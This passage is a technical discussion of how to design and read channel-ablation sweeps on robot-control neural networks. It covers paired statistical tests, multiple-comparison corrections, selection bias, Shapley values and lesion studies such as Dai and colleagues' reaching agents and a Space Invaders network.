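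Even with matched starts, the same agent may not get the same result twice. Abbas and Seraj ran an unedited policy on 16 seeds and got 14 successes, then ran it again on the same seeds and got 8. In their reruns with unchanged weights, about a third or more of the outcomes flipped. They suspect that the graphics processor doesn't compute the simulation identically each time, though they did not isolate the cause. The noise was smaller in *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026), where two equivalent runs of 2,400 episodes disagreed on 11.9% of episodes, while the average changed by only 0.42 percentage points. A sweep should therefore include at least one rerun of the intact agent, analysed as if a channel had been ablated. If the rerun appears to show an important channel, the noise is larger than the analysis assumes.

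The experimenter must also decide whether the agent samples its actions from its probabilities or always takes the most probable one. The choice should match how the agent normally runs, and it can change the result. In a maze, an agent without memory that always takes its most probable action may circle forever, whereas sampling would eventually break the loop. The same ablation could therefore look much more damaging without sampling.

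If both the agent and the simulator are deterministic, only new starts add information, because repeating an episode gives the same result. If the agent samples its actions, repeats are useful, but episodes from the same start are not independent observations. *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?* (2026) ran each start three times and computed its confidence intervals by resampling whole starts, keeping the repeats together.

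Some test conditions should differ from those in training, such as new lighting, textures or target positions, because a channel may matter only under those conditions. It is best to report each condition separately. If the intact agent succeeds in only 20% of episodes in dim light, no channel can have an importance above 0.2 in that condition, however much the agent relies on it.

On a physical robot, the intact and ablated agents should also alternate trials. *Mulligan* (2026) describes a policy that went from 13 successes in 20 trials to 0 in 8 on identical starts after an unrelated change to the lab. If the intact agent had run before the change and an ablated one after it, the ablated channel would have looked indispensable.

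### Is a drop of eleven targets real?

Suppose an intact agent reaches 101 of 125 targets (80.8%) and the agent without channel c reaches 90 (72.0%). The measured importance of c is 8.8 percentage points.

If the two results came from unrelated sets of episodes, the standard error of the difference would be

√(0.808 × 0.192/125 + 0.720 × 0.280/125) = 0.053

The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to either side, from about −2 to 19 points, so the result is compatible with no effect.

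But both agents faced the same targets, and this allows a sharper test. Targets that both reached, or that both missed, say nothing about which agent is better. What counts is how many targets the ablated agent lost (the intact agent reached them and the ablated one didn't) and how many it gained. If the channel made no difference, each disagreement would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss. McNemar's test computes how surprising the actual split would be. With b lost, c gained, n = b + c and m the smaller of b and c, the exact two-sided p-value is

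p = 2 × [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,m)] / 2ⁿ

(capped at 1), where C(n,j) is the number of ways to choose j items out of n. The same drop of eleven targets can lead to opposite conclusions:

| Analysis | Lost | Gained | 95% interval for the drop | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent samples | – | – | −2 to 19 points | 0.10 |
| Paired | 11 | 0 | 4 to 14 points | 0.001 |
| Paired | 30 | 19 | −2 to 20 points | 0.15 |

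With 11 lost and none gained, p is 2/2¹¹, or 0.00098, the chance that eleven coin tosses all land on the same side. With 30 lost and 19 gained, there are 49 disagreements, enough to use the approximation (|b − c| − 1)²/(b + c), which *When One Step Is Enough* (2026) uses when there are at least 25. The result is 100/49, or 2.04, which gives p = 0.15.

Pairing helped in the first case because the agents rarely disagreed. In the second case they disagreed on 49 targets. Two agents with these success rates would disagree on about 46 even if their results were unrelated, so testing both agents on the same targets gained nothing. This can happen in a noisy simulator, which is another reason to rerun the intact agent.

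Small drops take many episodes to detect. For two success rates p₁ and p₂ and independent episodes, the number needed per agent is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Here 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the drop if it is real. For a drop from 90% to 85%, this gives 7.85 × 0.2175/0.0025, or about 680 episodes per agent. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) gives about 356 for telling 60% from 70%.

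With paired episodes, the number needed depends on how often the agents disagree. If they disagree on a share d of n pairs, the smallest detectable change is roughly 2.8 × √(d/n). Abbas and Seraj put d at 0.3 and got about 27 points for 32 pairs, 19 for 64, 14 for 128 and 10 for 256. Detecting the fall from 90% to 85% would take about 310 pairs if the agents disagreed on 10% of episodes, and nearly 690 again if they disagreed on 22%, as they would if their results were unrelated.

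Readers often can't check whether a published result could be due to chance. Abuelsamen (2026), in *Learning Dexterous Manipulation*, surveyed 113 papers on robot hands and found that only 70 stated how many trials a success rate was based on.

### Testing 48 channels at once

If a layer has 48 channels and none of them matters, testing each at the 5% level produces 48 × 0.05 = 2.4 false alarms on average. (The exact McNemar test gives somewhat fewer, because its p-values can only take certain values.)

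The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. For 48 channels, the threshold becomes 0.05/48 = 0.00104, which keeps the chance of any false alarm across the sweep at 5% or less. The channel with 11 targets lost and none gained just passes, with p = 0.00098. With 10 lost and none gained, p would be 0.00195 and the channel would fail. Testing the same channels under three lighting conditions makes 144 tests and lowers the threshold to 0.00035.

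Holm's method gives the same protection and is never stricter. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less, and so on, stopping at the first result that exceeds 0.05. Abbas and Seraj used it when they tried edits on seven tasks, and their smallest p-value rose from 0.0037 to 0.026. If the aim is only to list candidate channels, one can instead control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false alarms on the list.

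A stricter threshold doesn't correct the measured size of the drops, and the largest measured drops are usually bigger than the true ones. Suppose again that none of the 48 channels matters, so every agent truly reaches 80.8% of targets, and that chance affects each run of 125 targets independently. Each measured rate then has a standard error of 3.5 points. The best and worst of 48 such measurements lie, on average, about 2.2 standard errors from the true rate. The sweep would therefore show an apparent drop of about 8 points for one channel and an apparent improvement of about 8 points for another.

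Real effects shrink as well, because a channel at the top of the ranking usually got there through both importance and bad luck, and on a second test only the importance remains. If true importances have a standard deviation of 3 points and measurement error one of 3.5, and both follow a bell curve, the expected fraction that survives is

3² / (3² + 3.5²) = 0.42

A channel whose measured effect is 12 points above the average would be about 5 points above it on retesting, assuming the effects follow a bell curve. If a few channels matter far more than the rest, that assumption is wrong and their measured effects will shrink less.

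Apparent improvements deserve more suspicion than drops. Training has adjusted the intact network to perform well, so one would expect few channels to be harmful, although Dai and colleagues did measure improvements in their robot arms. In an earlier study by Abbas and Seraj, a policy stacked cubes successfully in 36 of 64 episodes when it closed its gripper at a threshold of 0.4, compared with 23 at a threshold of 0.5 (p = 0.024). The improvement disappeared when they built the same shift into the network as a single weight and tested it on seven tasks, where the policy succeeded in 117 of 240 episodes with the change and 117 without it.

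Chance error in the intact agent's score also matters because all 48 comparisons use that score. If it is 4 points too high by chance, every channel looks 4 points more important than it is. If episodes are independent, the most efficient split gives the intact agent √48 (about seven) times as many episodes as each ablated agent.

A second evaluation on fresh episodes corrects for selection bias. After the sweep, the experimenter picks, say, the channels with the five largest drops and the three largest improvements, plus a few random channels from the middle to check whether the sweep missed anything. These ablations and the intact agent are then run on new starts, with the same measure and replacement value, which must not change. For the eight channels with the largest changes, the Bonferroni threshold is 0.05/8 = 0.00625. The reported importance should come from the second run alone.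 The size of that run should depend on the smallest drop worth detecting, since the drops measured in the first run are inflated.

### The cost of a sweep and how to lower it

Testing 48 channels and the intact agent on 125 targets takes 49 × 125 = 6,125 episodes. In Dai and colleagues' reaching task, that would take about five hours in real time, though a simulator can run faster. But 125 targets are enough to detect only large effects. Detecting a fall in success rate from 90% to 85% at the Bonferroni threshold requires about 1,480 independent episodes per agent, or about 72,500 for the whole sweep.

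Testing every unit takes much longer in large policies. In the policy that Abbas and Seraj studied, one layer of the language model has 16,384 hidden units, and the shorter episodes last 30 seconds. Running 125 episodes for each unit in that layer, 16 at a time and at real-time speed, would take 44 days.

To reduce the number of live episodes, one can screen all channels on recorded frames and test live only those that noticeably change the actions. Abbas and Seraj used recorded decisions to reject several weight edits before any live test. Such a screen can miss channels for the reasons given above, and it can also rank a worse candidate above a better one. Some of their edits aimed to make the policy act as it would under a clearer instruction. Of these, the edit that matched best on recordings succeeded in 43 of 64 live episodes, while a simpler one succeeded in 55. Running live episodes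 for a random sample of the rejected channels gives an estimate of how many important ones the screen missed.

Another is to test every channel in a few live episodes and continue with the ones that look important. With 16 episodes, only an enormous drop stands out, and Abbas and Seraj call a screen of that size "a filter, not evidence".

It is tempting to watch the results come in and stop once a drop looks convincing. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, warns that researchers often do this when they intervene on networks, and that ordinary confidence intervals don't allow for it, since every extra look is another chance for luck to produce a convincing result. Sequential tests do allow for it. The one that Snyder and colleagues propose works like a bet against the claim that the ablated agent is just as good. It starts with a stake X = 1. After each pair of episodes,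 it multiplies X by

1 + ξ × (intact agent's score − ablated agent's score)

where the scores lie between 0 and 1 and ξ, also between 0 and 1, is the size of the bet. If the ablated agent is at least as good on average, X has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 20 is at most 1 in 20. The experimenter can therefore stop as soon as X reaches 20 and still keep to the 5% level. With ξ fixed at 0.5, each lost target multiplies X by 1.5 and each gained target halves it, so eight lost targets with none gained are enough. (The actual procedure adjusts ξ using the earlier episodes.) For 48 channels, X has to reach 960, which takes 17.

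Snyder and colleagues report using up to 70% fewer episodes than standard fixed-size tests. In a sweep, the reduction comes from channels with large effects, because a test of an unimportant channel will normally run to its limit. Stopping a test as soon as the result looks convincing also exaggerates the drop, so these channels need fresh episodes too.

Asiaee also shows how to concentrate tests where failures occur without distorting the average. The same idea works for targets. If targets in one corner make up 10% of the test but get half of the episodes, each corner episode gets a weight of 0.2 and every other episode gets 1.8.

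### Repeating the sweep on other training runs

A sweep of one network describes only that network, however many episodes it includes. *Simple Agentic Memory for Generalist Robot Policies* evaluated each variant over 2,400 episodes with three random seeds, but notes that these seeds repeat one trained model and are not three training runs. A general claim, such as that policies trained with domain randomisation depend on more channels, requires several networks trained from different random starts, and its sample size is the number of networks.

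Gao and colleagues measured how much scores vary between training runs. Three runs of their final recipe scored 0.908, 0.912 and 0.902 on the 433 scenes. They treat a difference between two versions of the recipe as real only if it exceeds 0.020 with three training runs each, or 0.034 with one. Most researchers can do only a few runs, and for this situation *Physical AI* passes on advice from reinforcement learning to use confidence intervals, curves that show the share of runs above each score, and the interquartile mean, which leaves out the top and bottom quarters of the scores so that one outlier can't dominate the average.

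Averaging a sweep's results channel by channel across runs makes no sense, because channel 12 in one network has no particular relation to channel 12 in another. Runs can instead be compared by their overall pattern, such as how many channels in each layer cause a drop of more than 10 points or what share of the total drop comes from the top three channels.

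## Reading skewed importance across layers

Dai and colleagues ablated each convolutional channel in eight of their agents. Many channels made little difference, while a few in the first layer mattered a great deal. The agents may have relied mainly on those few channels, but several more mundane explanations would produce the same pattern.

### Eight agents, 48 channels each

For each of the eight combinations of robot, randomisation and proprioception, Dai and colleagues trained five networks from different random starts and swept only the best one. They took the architecture from a network that Rusu, Večerík and colleagues trained to reach for targets with a simulated Jaco arm (*Sim-to-Real Robot Learning from Pixels with Progressive Nets*, 2016). The architecture has 16 channels in the first convolutional layer and 32 in the second, so sweeping one agent means testing 48 channels.

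Dai and colleagues set each channel's activations to zero in turn and ran the agent on a fixed set of targets. They used all 80 test targets for the Fetch and 125 for the Jaco, which form one flat slice of its full grid of 250. They ran this sweep twice for every agent, once with the simulator's standard images and once with random noise added to them. At one episode per target, this comes to about 80,000 episodes.

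The Fetch agents lost very little performance to ablation, with one exception in the first version of the study. When Dai and colleagues removed one first-layer channel from the agent trained with proprioception and without randomisation, the agent failed on 40% of the targets. They thought the channel was probably strongly, but not exclusively, involved in locating the target. They also describe all the Fetch agents as robust to ablation on noisy images. If that includes this agent, the channel mattered much less when the images were noisy, which would be odd if it were the agent's main means of finding the target.

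The damage from ablation varied far more in the Jaco agents. Ablating several of the first-layer channels lowered the success rate, as did ablating several in the second layer, but by less. Importance varied more across the first layer, which contained a few very important channels.

Some ablations improved agents that were performing below their best. The weak agent on standard images appears to be the Jaco agent trained with randomisation and without proprioception. Dai and colleagues name it in the figure's caption, and their results table gives that setting an average success rate of 0.650, against 0.983 for its Fetch counterpart. Their revised text names a Fetch agent instead, which looks like a slip. The Jaco agent had trained on constantly changing colours and textures, so the simulator's plain scenes were new to it. If a channel responded misleadingly to plain surfaces, removing it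 would help. Luck could also explain an improvement. At a success rate of 65% on 125 targets, the best of 48 ablations with no real effect would show a gain of about 9 percentage points if their results were independent.

### Did randomisation make the agents more redundant?

Dai and colleagues expected domain randomisation to produce more redundant representations, so that an agent would lose less with any one channel gone. Their verdict changed between versions. In the first, they saw no advantage on standard images but a clear one on noisy images, where the randomised Jaco agents did better after ablation, both in general and in the worst case. They took this as a sign of redundancy. In the revision that Dai and colleagues released in February 2020, randomisation did not reduce the variability between ablations, contrary to their hypothesis. (Dai and colleagues published the journal version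 in *Neurocomputing* in 2022.)

The first reading has a weakness that is easy to miss in a plot of this kind. Success after ablation is not importance. An agent that starts higher will usually end higher, even if it loses just as much. The intact Jaco agents started from very different levels, as these averages over five training runs and the full grid of targets show:

| Domain randomisation | Proprioception | Standard images | Noisy images |
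|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | 0.995 | 0.635 |
| no | yes | 0.995 | 0.478 |
| yes | no | 0.650 | 0.575 |
| yes | yes | 0.991 | 0.896 |

With proprioception and noisy images, the randomised agent scores 0.896 intact and the non-randomised agent scores 0.478. If ablating a channel lowered each score by 0.10, they would fall to about 0.80 and 0.38. The randomised agent would look much sturdier after ablation, although both had lost the same amount. There is also a bias in the opposite direction, because the non-randomised agent has only about half as much to lose. In the revised figure, Dai and colleagues mark each agent's intact score so that readers can calculate the drop.

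Even with that correction, the comparison includes only two randomised and two unrandomised networks per robot. Choosing the best of five training runs also tends to select agents with near-maximum performance, where the effects of small damage are hardest to detect. The sweep provides no good evidence that randomisation spreads computation over more channels, but it is too small to rule that out.

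### Putting numbers on the unevenness

Suppose a layer has 16 channels. Removing one of them lowers the success rate by 40 points, another by 20, two more by 5 each, and the other twelve by nothing. The mean drop is 4.4 points, the same as if removing each channel lowered the success rate by 4.4 points. The mean should therefore always be reported with the median. Here the median is zero, which shows that removing most of the channels had no measurable effect.

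The best plot shows the drops from largest to smallest, with one point per channel. For the invented layer, it would show two high points, a low step and a long flat tail. Dai and colleagues also plotted one point per channel, which is much better than a bar showing the average because a reader can see whether one channel or ten account for the spread.

A simple measure of concentration is the share of the total drop that belongs to the top few channels. In the invented layer, the top two hold 60 of 70 points, or 86%. Another is the effective number of channels:

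N = (sum of the drops)² / (sum of the squared drops)

N is 16 if all 16 drops are equal and 1 if only one channel matters. For the invented layer, N is 70²/2,050, or about 2.4. Unlike the top-two share, N doesn't require deciding in advance how many channels count as "the top few".

Both measures are unreliable when the drops are noisy. Some drops will be negative, and if they nearly cancel the positive ones, the total is close to zero and a share of it is meaningless. One can leave the negative drops in the plot and compute the share from the positive ones only, but noise alone will still make two channels look important. If no channel matters and the measured drops scatter around zero in a bell curve, the two largest of 16 will make up roughly 48% of the positive total, and the two largest of 32 about 29%. A 16-channel layer will therefore tend to look more concentrated than a 32-channel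 layer even if no channel in either matters.

In a truly skewed layer, by contrast, noise makes importance look more even. If each drop in the invented layer had a measurement error of 3.5 points, some of the twelve useless channels would show positive drops by chance. These would raise the total and lower the top two channels' share from 86% to about 69%.

The plot therefore needs a noise band. The experimenter reruns the intact agent, perhaps 20 times, and shades the range that contains nearly all the scores. If the scores have a standard deviation of 3.5 points, the band extends about 7 points above and below the intact average. In the invented layer, the drops of 40 and 20 fall far outside the band, while the drops of 5 fall inside it. These results indicate that two channels matter, two others might, and the rest have no detectable effect.

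In a fully deterministic simulation, every rerun gives the same score, so the band has no width. A second test with the target grid shifted by half a spacing then gives a rough idea of how much a drop in score depends on the choice of targets.

### Explanations for a skewed early layer

The plot may still be skewed after all this, and more so in the first layer than in the second, as it was for the Jaco. Chance may have contributed, since channels rank at the top of a sweep partly by bad luck. A second run on new targets would check for that. The next thing to check is the score itself.

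The arm only has to come within 10 centimetres of the target's centre to succeed, which is lenient, especially for the Fetch. The Fetch's targets lie in a rectangle of 21 by 31 centimetres, and a circle with a 10-centimetre radius covers 48% of it, so an arm that always went to the middle of the table would succeed nearly half the time (somewhat less often on a grid that includes the edges). The Jaco's targets lie in a cube with sides of 40 centimetres, and a sphere of the same radius fills only 6.5% of it. An agent that can no longer locate the target but still controls its arm might therefore lose 50 points on the Fetch and more than 90 on the Jaco.

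Some of the contrast between the robots could come from this alone. It also puts the one important Fetch channel in a different light, because a failure rate of 40% is most of what an arm could lose by not knowing where the target is. (An agent can do worse if it loses track of the arm as well. When Dai and colleagues made the robot invisible, the Fetch agents' success rates fell to between 0 and 2.3%.)

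A success rate at its ceiling can also create skew, because it misses damage that only slows the arm. Ten channels might each slow the arm by several steps and still sit in the flat tail, while the one channel that pushes it past the 20-step limit stands out. To detect the slowing, the experimenter can log the step at which each episode succeeded and recompute the whole sweep under any shorter limit without running it again. Testing a smaller tolerance requires new episodes, because the simulator ends an episode as soon as the arm comes within 10 centimetres of the target.

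**The first layer has half as many channels as the second**, so each one does, on average, twice as large a share of its layer's work. This would explain larger drops in the first layer, but not why two channels there matter and their neighbours don't. A fairer comparison would remove second-layer channels in random pairs, since 2 of 32 is the same share as 1 of 16, although removing channels together raises problems of its own, which belong in the discussion of redundancy. Another option is to sweep a network whose layers are equally wide. Rusu and colleagues also trained a narrow version of their network with eight channels in each convolutional layer. It isn't a perfect stand-in, because it learned more slowly in simulation and ended up performing worse, but width could not explain a difference between its layers.

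The agent may also have fewer working channels than its architecture specifies. Dai and colleagues found several "dead" filters in the first layer of the Jaco agents, especially in the one with both randomisation and proprioception. Zeroing a channel that already outputs zero on every frame changes nothing, so its importance is exactly zero. If six of a layer's 16 channels are dead, the layer effectively has ten, and the six zeros are not evidence of how those ten share the work. Dead channels are easy to find by looking for channels that never rise above zero on recorded frames. They also serve as a control, because if removing one changes the score, either the simulator is noisy or the ablation code has a bug.

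First-layer channels are used more widely downstream than second-layer channels. Each one feeds all 32 channels of the second layer, so removing it can disturb everything the second layer passes on. Removing a second-layer channel leaves the other 31 unchanged. With Rusu and colleagues' filter sizes, each second-layer channel is a 6 by 6 grid, so removing one takes away 36 of the next layer's 1,152 visual inputs.

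As with width, this could explain why the first layer is more fragile overall, but it doesn't easily explain skew within the layer, because all 16 channels have the same number of outgoing connections. Those connections may differ in strength, though, and an experimenter can test them one at a time by zeroing only the 25 weights connecting channel c to one second-layer channel, rather than removing channel c everywhere, and repeating this for all 32 second-layer channels. If zeroing a single connection accounts for most of the damage, channel c matters because of how that one second-layer channel uses it. If zeroing each connection does a little damage, broad use is the better explanation.

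**Larger activations.** Zeroing a channel that averages 8.0 disturbs the network more than zeroing one that averages 0.1, but later layers may need the large value only as a constant offset. Such a channel ranks near the bottom under mean ablation.

A channel's effect on the next layer is its activation multiplied by its outgoing weights. A small activation with large weights can have the same effect as a large activation with small weights, so the scale of an activation is partly arbitrary. When looking for a trend in importance, it is better to plot importance against how much this product varies from frame to frame than against average activation.

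The skew may reflect **real specialisation**, where a few channels carry something that the policy needs and can't get elsewhere. This explanation becomes more plausible as the others are ruled out. If it is right, the same channels should matter most under both zero and mean ablation, on new targets and under a stricter time limit. The failures should also have something in common, such as an arm that always stops short on one side of the table, and the pattern should recur across training runs. Dai and colleagues had five networks for each setting but ran the ablation sweep on only one, so we can't tell from their results whether a few dominant first-layer channels are typical of Jaco agents or peculiar to the networks that performed best. Whether skew also reflects how varied a layer's filters are is a separate question about what the filters respond to.

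More than one of these explanations can be true at once. For the Jaco agents, a narrower first layer with some dead channels and broad connections to the second would be enough to produce larger drops when first-layer channels are ablated. The most extreme drops would also require one or two specialised channels.

### When the fragile layer depends on the task

In *How Do You Act?*, Meyes, Schneider and Meisen (2020) found that whether the earlier layer was the more fragile one depended on the task. Their agent received state variables, such as the angle of a pole, instead of images. Its network had two fully connected hidden layers, with 400 units in the first and 300 in the second. They trained it separately on three classic control problems: swinging a hanging pole upright on a cart and keeping it there, only balancing a pole on a cart, and swinging up a pendulum without a cart.

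They removed blocks of neighbouring units by setting their activations to zero, with block sizes from 5% to 90% of a layer. For each size, they slid the block along the layer ten units at a time and ran the agent at every position. With blocks of 30%, the results were:

| Task | First layer damaged | Second layer damaged |
|---|---|---|
| Cart: swing up and balance | mostly worse | much worse |
| Cart: balance only | no effect | much worse, with two exceptions |
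| Pendulum: swing up | mostly worse | often little effect, sometimes better |

The balancing agent could generally lose half of its first layer without harm, while the pendulum agent hardly suffered from losing a third of its second layer. The layers' different widths can't explain why a different layer was fragile in each agent, since 30% is the same share of a layer whatever its width.

Meyes and colleagues suggest that the first layer represents how to swing the pole up and the second how to control the cart. This fits the table, but any two of these tasks have something in common, so one could have found a similar explanation for almost any pattern. They also describe only one trained agent per task. Training several agents on each task and checking whether the same layer is fragile every time would be a better test.

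Their results also show a skew like the one in Dai and colleagues' sweep. When they removed a block of 20 units (5% of the first layer) from the agent that swings up a pole with a cart, the return stayed close to normal for almost all blocks, but removing units 100 to 119 or units 270 to 289 made the agent fail. Removing a whole block doesn't show which of its 20 units mattered, or whether the failure depended on losing several of them. The order of units in a fully connected layer is also arbitrary, so the units in a block are no more related to each other than any other 20 units in the layer.

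These findings don't contradict the Jaco results, because a convolutional layer that receives pixels serves a different function from a fully connected layer that receives an angle and a velocity. But they do show that the first layer isn't always the most fragile, as it was in some reaching agents.

### Weight size as a shortcut

A sweep takes thousands of episodes, while measuring a network's weights takes less than a second. If large weights marked the important channels, most of the sweep would be unnecessary. Researchers who prune networks often make this assumption. They usually score each convolutional filter by the sum of the absolute values of its weights (the ℓ1-norm) and remove the filters with the lowest sums first.

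Chen, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Are the High-Weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?*, tested the assumption on single weights. They trained three image classifiers (LeNet-5, ResNet-18 and ResNet-50) on two image datasets, then ranked the weights twice, by absolute size and by how much accuracy the network lost when they set that one weight to zero. If the two rankings were unrelated, their top tenths would overlap by about 10%. The best overlap they found was slightly above 25%. Size is therefore better than guessing, but choosing the top tenth by size would still miss about three quarters of the most important weights.

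The true relationship may be somewhat closer than that. Removing one of the millions of weights in a large network changes the accuracy so little that the importance ranking is mostly noise, which pulls the overlap towards 10%. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this and consider the ranking most reliable for LeNet-5, the smallest of the three networks. They also report no variance estimates.

The large weights clearly matter as a group. When Chen and colleagues added the same small amount to every weight in the top tenth of ResNet-18, accuracy on one set of images fell by 45 percentage points, compared with 6 for a random tenth. Multiplying the weights had an even more uneven effect, but multiplication changes large weights more. On the other set of images, however, subtracting a small amount lowered accuracy by 16 points for the top tenth and by 21 for each of three tenths in the lower half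 of the ranking. Chen and colleagues are skeptical of such reversals, which appeared only with particular combinations of images and operations.

In another experiment, Chen and colleagues set a tenth of the weights to zero and kept them there while retraining the rest. The two larger networks recovered unless that tenth contained the largest weights. When they divided the top tenth more finely, the lasting damage came from a narrow band around the largest 0.1%. So a few very large weights seem hard to replace, which is a much weaker claim than saying that importance rises steadily with size.

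A weight isn't a channel, as Chen and colleagues themselves stress, and for channels there is a more basic objection. Take a first-layer channel whose output passes through a ReLU. Multiply its filter's weights and bias by 10, and divide by 10 all the weights that the second layer applies to the channel. For any number z,

ReLU(10z) / 10 = ReLU(z)

so the second layer receives exactly what it did before, and the policy behaves identically on every frame. The channel's ℓ1-norm is now ten times as large, and its importance hasn't changed. Training doesn't usually produce such extreme differences in scale, so the norm may still be a useful hint in practice, but it can't be a measure of importance in its own right. Multiplying the size of a filter's weights by the size of its outgoing weights removes this particular problem. It still ignores how often the channel is active and whether another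 channel could take over.

Dai and colleagues' agents provide limited evidence on this. Domain randomisation shifted the ℓ1-norms of the second-layer filters upwards but did not noticeably change those in the first layer. Yet according to their revised account, randomisation did not make the effects of ablation less variable, and the most important channels were in the first layer.

Anyone who has already run a sweep can check the shortcut on their own policy by comparing the four channels with the largest norms to the four with the largest drops. In a layer of 16 channels, two unrelated rankings would share one of the four on average, two or more about a quarter of the time, and three or more less than 3% of the time. Norms therefore start to look useful for choosing which channels to test first in the next network when the overlap is about three.

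## Redundant and interacting channels

In the earlier example, two channels, A and B, both encode the target's position, and the later layers need only one of them. Removing either channel alone doesn't change the success rate, but removing both lowers it by 60 points. A one-at-a-time sweep therefore puts A and B in the flat tail. This is another reason Dai and colleagues' sweep couldn't show whether domain randomisation makes a policy more redundant.

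### Dividing the credit

The Shapley value gives A and B 30 points each. Lloyd Shapley devised it in the 1950s as a fair way to divide what a group earns among its members. For a policy, the experimenter removes all the channels one after another in some order and credits each with the drop in score when it goes. If A goes before B, A gets 0 and B gets 60, and if B goes first it is the other way round. The average over all possible orders is 30 each. The same average can be written as

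φ(c) = Σ [s!(n − s − 1)!/n!] × [J(S and c) − J(S)]

Here n is the number of channels, the sum runs over every set S of channels that doesn't include c, s is the number of channels in S, and J(S) is the score when only the channels in S are working.

The channels' Shapley values add up to the difference between the intact score and the score with every channel removed. A channel that never changes the score gets zero, and two interchangeable channels get the same value. Ghorbani and Zou (2020), in *Neuron Shapley*, add the condition that if the score is the sum of two scores, each channel's value is the sum of its values for those two scores. No other formula satisfies all of these conditions.

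Forty-eight channels can be removed in about 10⁶¹ orders, so in practice one draws perhaps 1,000 orders at random and averages over them. Running one episode after each removal takes 48,000 episodes and gives each channel's value a standard error of at most about 3 percentage points of success rate.

The formula gives every size of S the same total weight, 1/n. In a 48-channel policy, the drop measured by an ordinary sweep, with all the other channels in place, therefore gets a weight of only 1/48 in the Shapley value. The remaining weight goes to drops measured in policies that have already lost other channels, on average about half of them. Many of those policies would fail at everything, and their activations may be unlike any that occurred in training. The Shapley value therefore describes how much each channel contributes on average across all these damaged policies, and a sweep is still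 better for predicting the effect of removing a single channel.

The value also hides how two channels interact. In each row below, the entries are points of success rate:

| Arrangement | Cost of removing A | Cost of removing B | Cost of removing both | Shapley value of A | Shapley value of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| The policy needs both | 60 | 60 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
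| Each does half the work | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 | 30 |
| A does harm unless B suppresses it | 0 | 60 | 0 | −30 | 30 |

The first three rows have identical Shapley values, so only the removal results distinguish them. Shapley values also divide credit among channels that share a contribution. If ten channels carried the same 60 points, each would get 6 and none would stand out. Fakhar, Dixit and colleagues (2024), in *Downstream network transformations dissociate neural activity from causal functional contributions*, compare this to an orchestra, where each string player has a small value because the others cover for a missing one, while the section as a whole has a large value.

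### A Space Invaders agent with 19 neurons

Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, found a real example of the case in the last row of the table. Their agent played Space Invaders. A separate network compressed each game frame into six numbers, and the agent received the numbers for two frames at a time so that it could tell which way the shots were moving. The agent had 19 neurons and 51 connections. Twelve of the neurons took in the numbers, and six stood for the possible actions.

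Fakhar and Hilgetag evolved this network instead of training it with gradients. They generated many variants, mutated and recombined the best ones, and kept the best network from 32 such runs. It had reached 1,300 points during evolution but averaged 337 afterwards, compared with 148 for random play. When they fed it random numbers instead of game frames, it scored 175.

They then removed each neuron and each connection on its own, with 512 runs of 16 games for every lesion. For the Shapley analysis they drew 1,000 random orderings of the neurons and 1,000 of the connections, which came to about 70,000 combinations of lesions at 16 games each. Three results seem to contradict each other:

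- Removing neuron 0, with all 11 of its connections, changed the score very little.
- Cutting only neuron 0's connection to itself did more damage than any other single lesion.
- The Shapley analysis ranked neuron 0 first among the neurons.

Neuron 0 stands for "no action". One of the inputs, neuron −4, excites it, and its connection to itself is negative and holds it down. With that connection cut, neuron 0 becomes so active that it wins out over the other actions, and the agent stands still and gets shot. With the whole neuron gone, "no action" can't win, so the agent keeps moving and firing. Cutting only the connection from −4 to 0 is harmless as well, and cutting it together with the self-connection restores the score. This is the last row of the table, with the input from −4 as A and the self-connection as B. The Shapley values match too, since the connection from −4 has a large negative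 value and the self-connection has the highest value of all. (Neurologists call it the Sprague effect when a second lesion reverses the damage from a first. They first described it in cats.)

The neuron's own top rank is harder to explain. If removing neuron 0 from the intact network barely lowers performance, it can rank first only if removing it lowers performance a lot when other neurons are already missing. Fakhar and Hilgetag attribute the rank to the self-connection. That can't be the whole explanation, because removing neuron 0 always removes both the self-connection and the input from −4. They analysed pairs of connections but not pairs of neurons, so it is unclear which missing neurons make neuron 0 matter.

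They also measured how much each single lesion changed the correlations between the neurons' activities. The lesions that changed these correlations most also lowered the score most, but the changes were unrelated to the Shapley values. The agreement between the two single-lesion measures does not confirm the ranking from single lesions, because both measures can miss an interaction.

It is debatable how far this result applies to a convolutional policy. The agent was weak compared with a person, who averages 1,652 points, or a good deep network, which averages 1,976. Fakhar and Hilgetag never lesioned the network that processes the images, and some of their lesions disabled an action, which no channel sweep does. It may also matter that the agent was evolved. Evolution added a connection to suppress a harmful input when it could have removed the input. Gradient training adjusts every weight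 at once and might well have shrunk the weight on that input.

This arrangement could easily occur in a convolutional network, though. Suppose two first-layer channels both respond to glare on the table, and a second-layer filter weights one positively and the other negatively, so their responses to the glare cancel. Removing either channel alone would leave the other's response uncancelled, while removing both would do no harm. Fakhar and Hilgetag's agent is good evidence that single lesions can mislead even in a tiny network, but it doesn't show how often they do in a larger one.

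### Pairs that cost more than their sum

In a 2019 study of a handwritten-digit classifier, Meyes and colleagues also removed pairs of the 20 units in the first hidden layer. Removing some pairs reduced accuracy by more than the two single removals added together. For one pair, the network still recognised more than half of the sixes when either unit was removed alone, but misclassified them when both were removed. They conclude that different units represent some features redundantly.

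If removing two units together causes errors that removing either one alone does not, the units may be redundant, but a score with a threshold can produce the same result without any redundancy. Suppose the correct digit leads its closest rival by 1.0, and two units that respond to different parts of the digit each contribute 0.6 to the lead. Removing either one leaves a lead of 0.4 and a correct answer, while removing both leaves −0.2 and a wrong answer, even though neither unit duplicates the other. Measuring the lead itself would show that the two effects simply add, since removing both units lowers it by 1.2, the sum of the separate drops of 0.6. An arm that must come within 10 centimetres of its target has the same kind of threshold, so pairs of channels should also be compared on a continuous measure, such as the final distance to the target.

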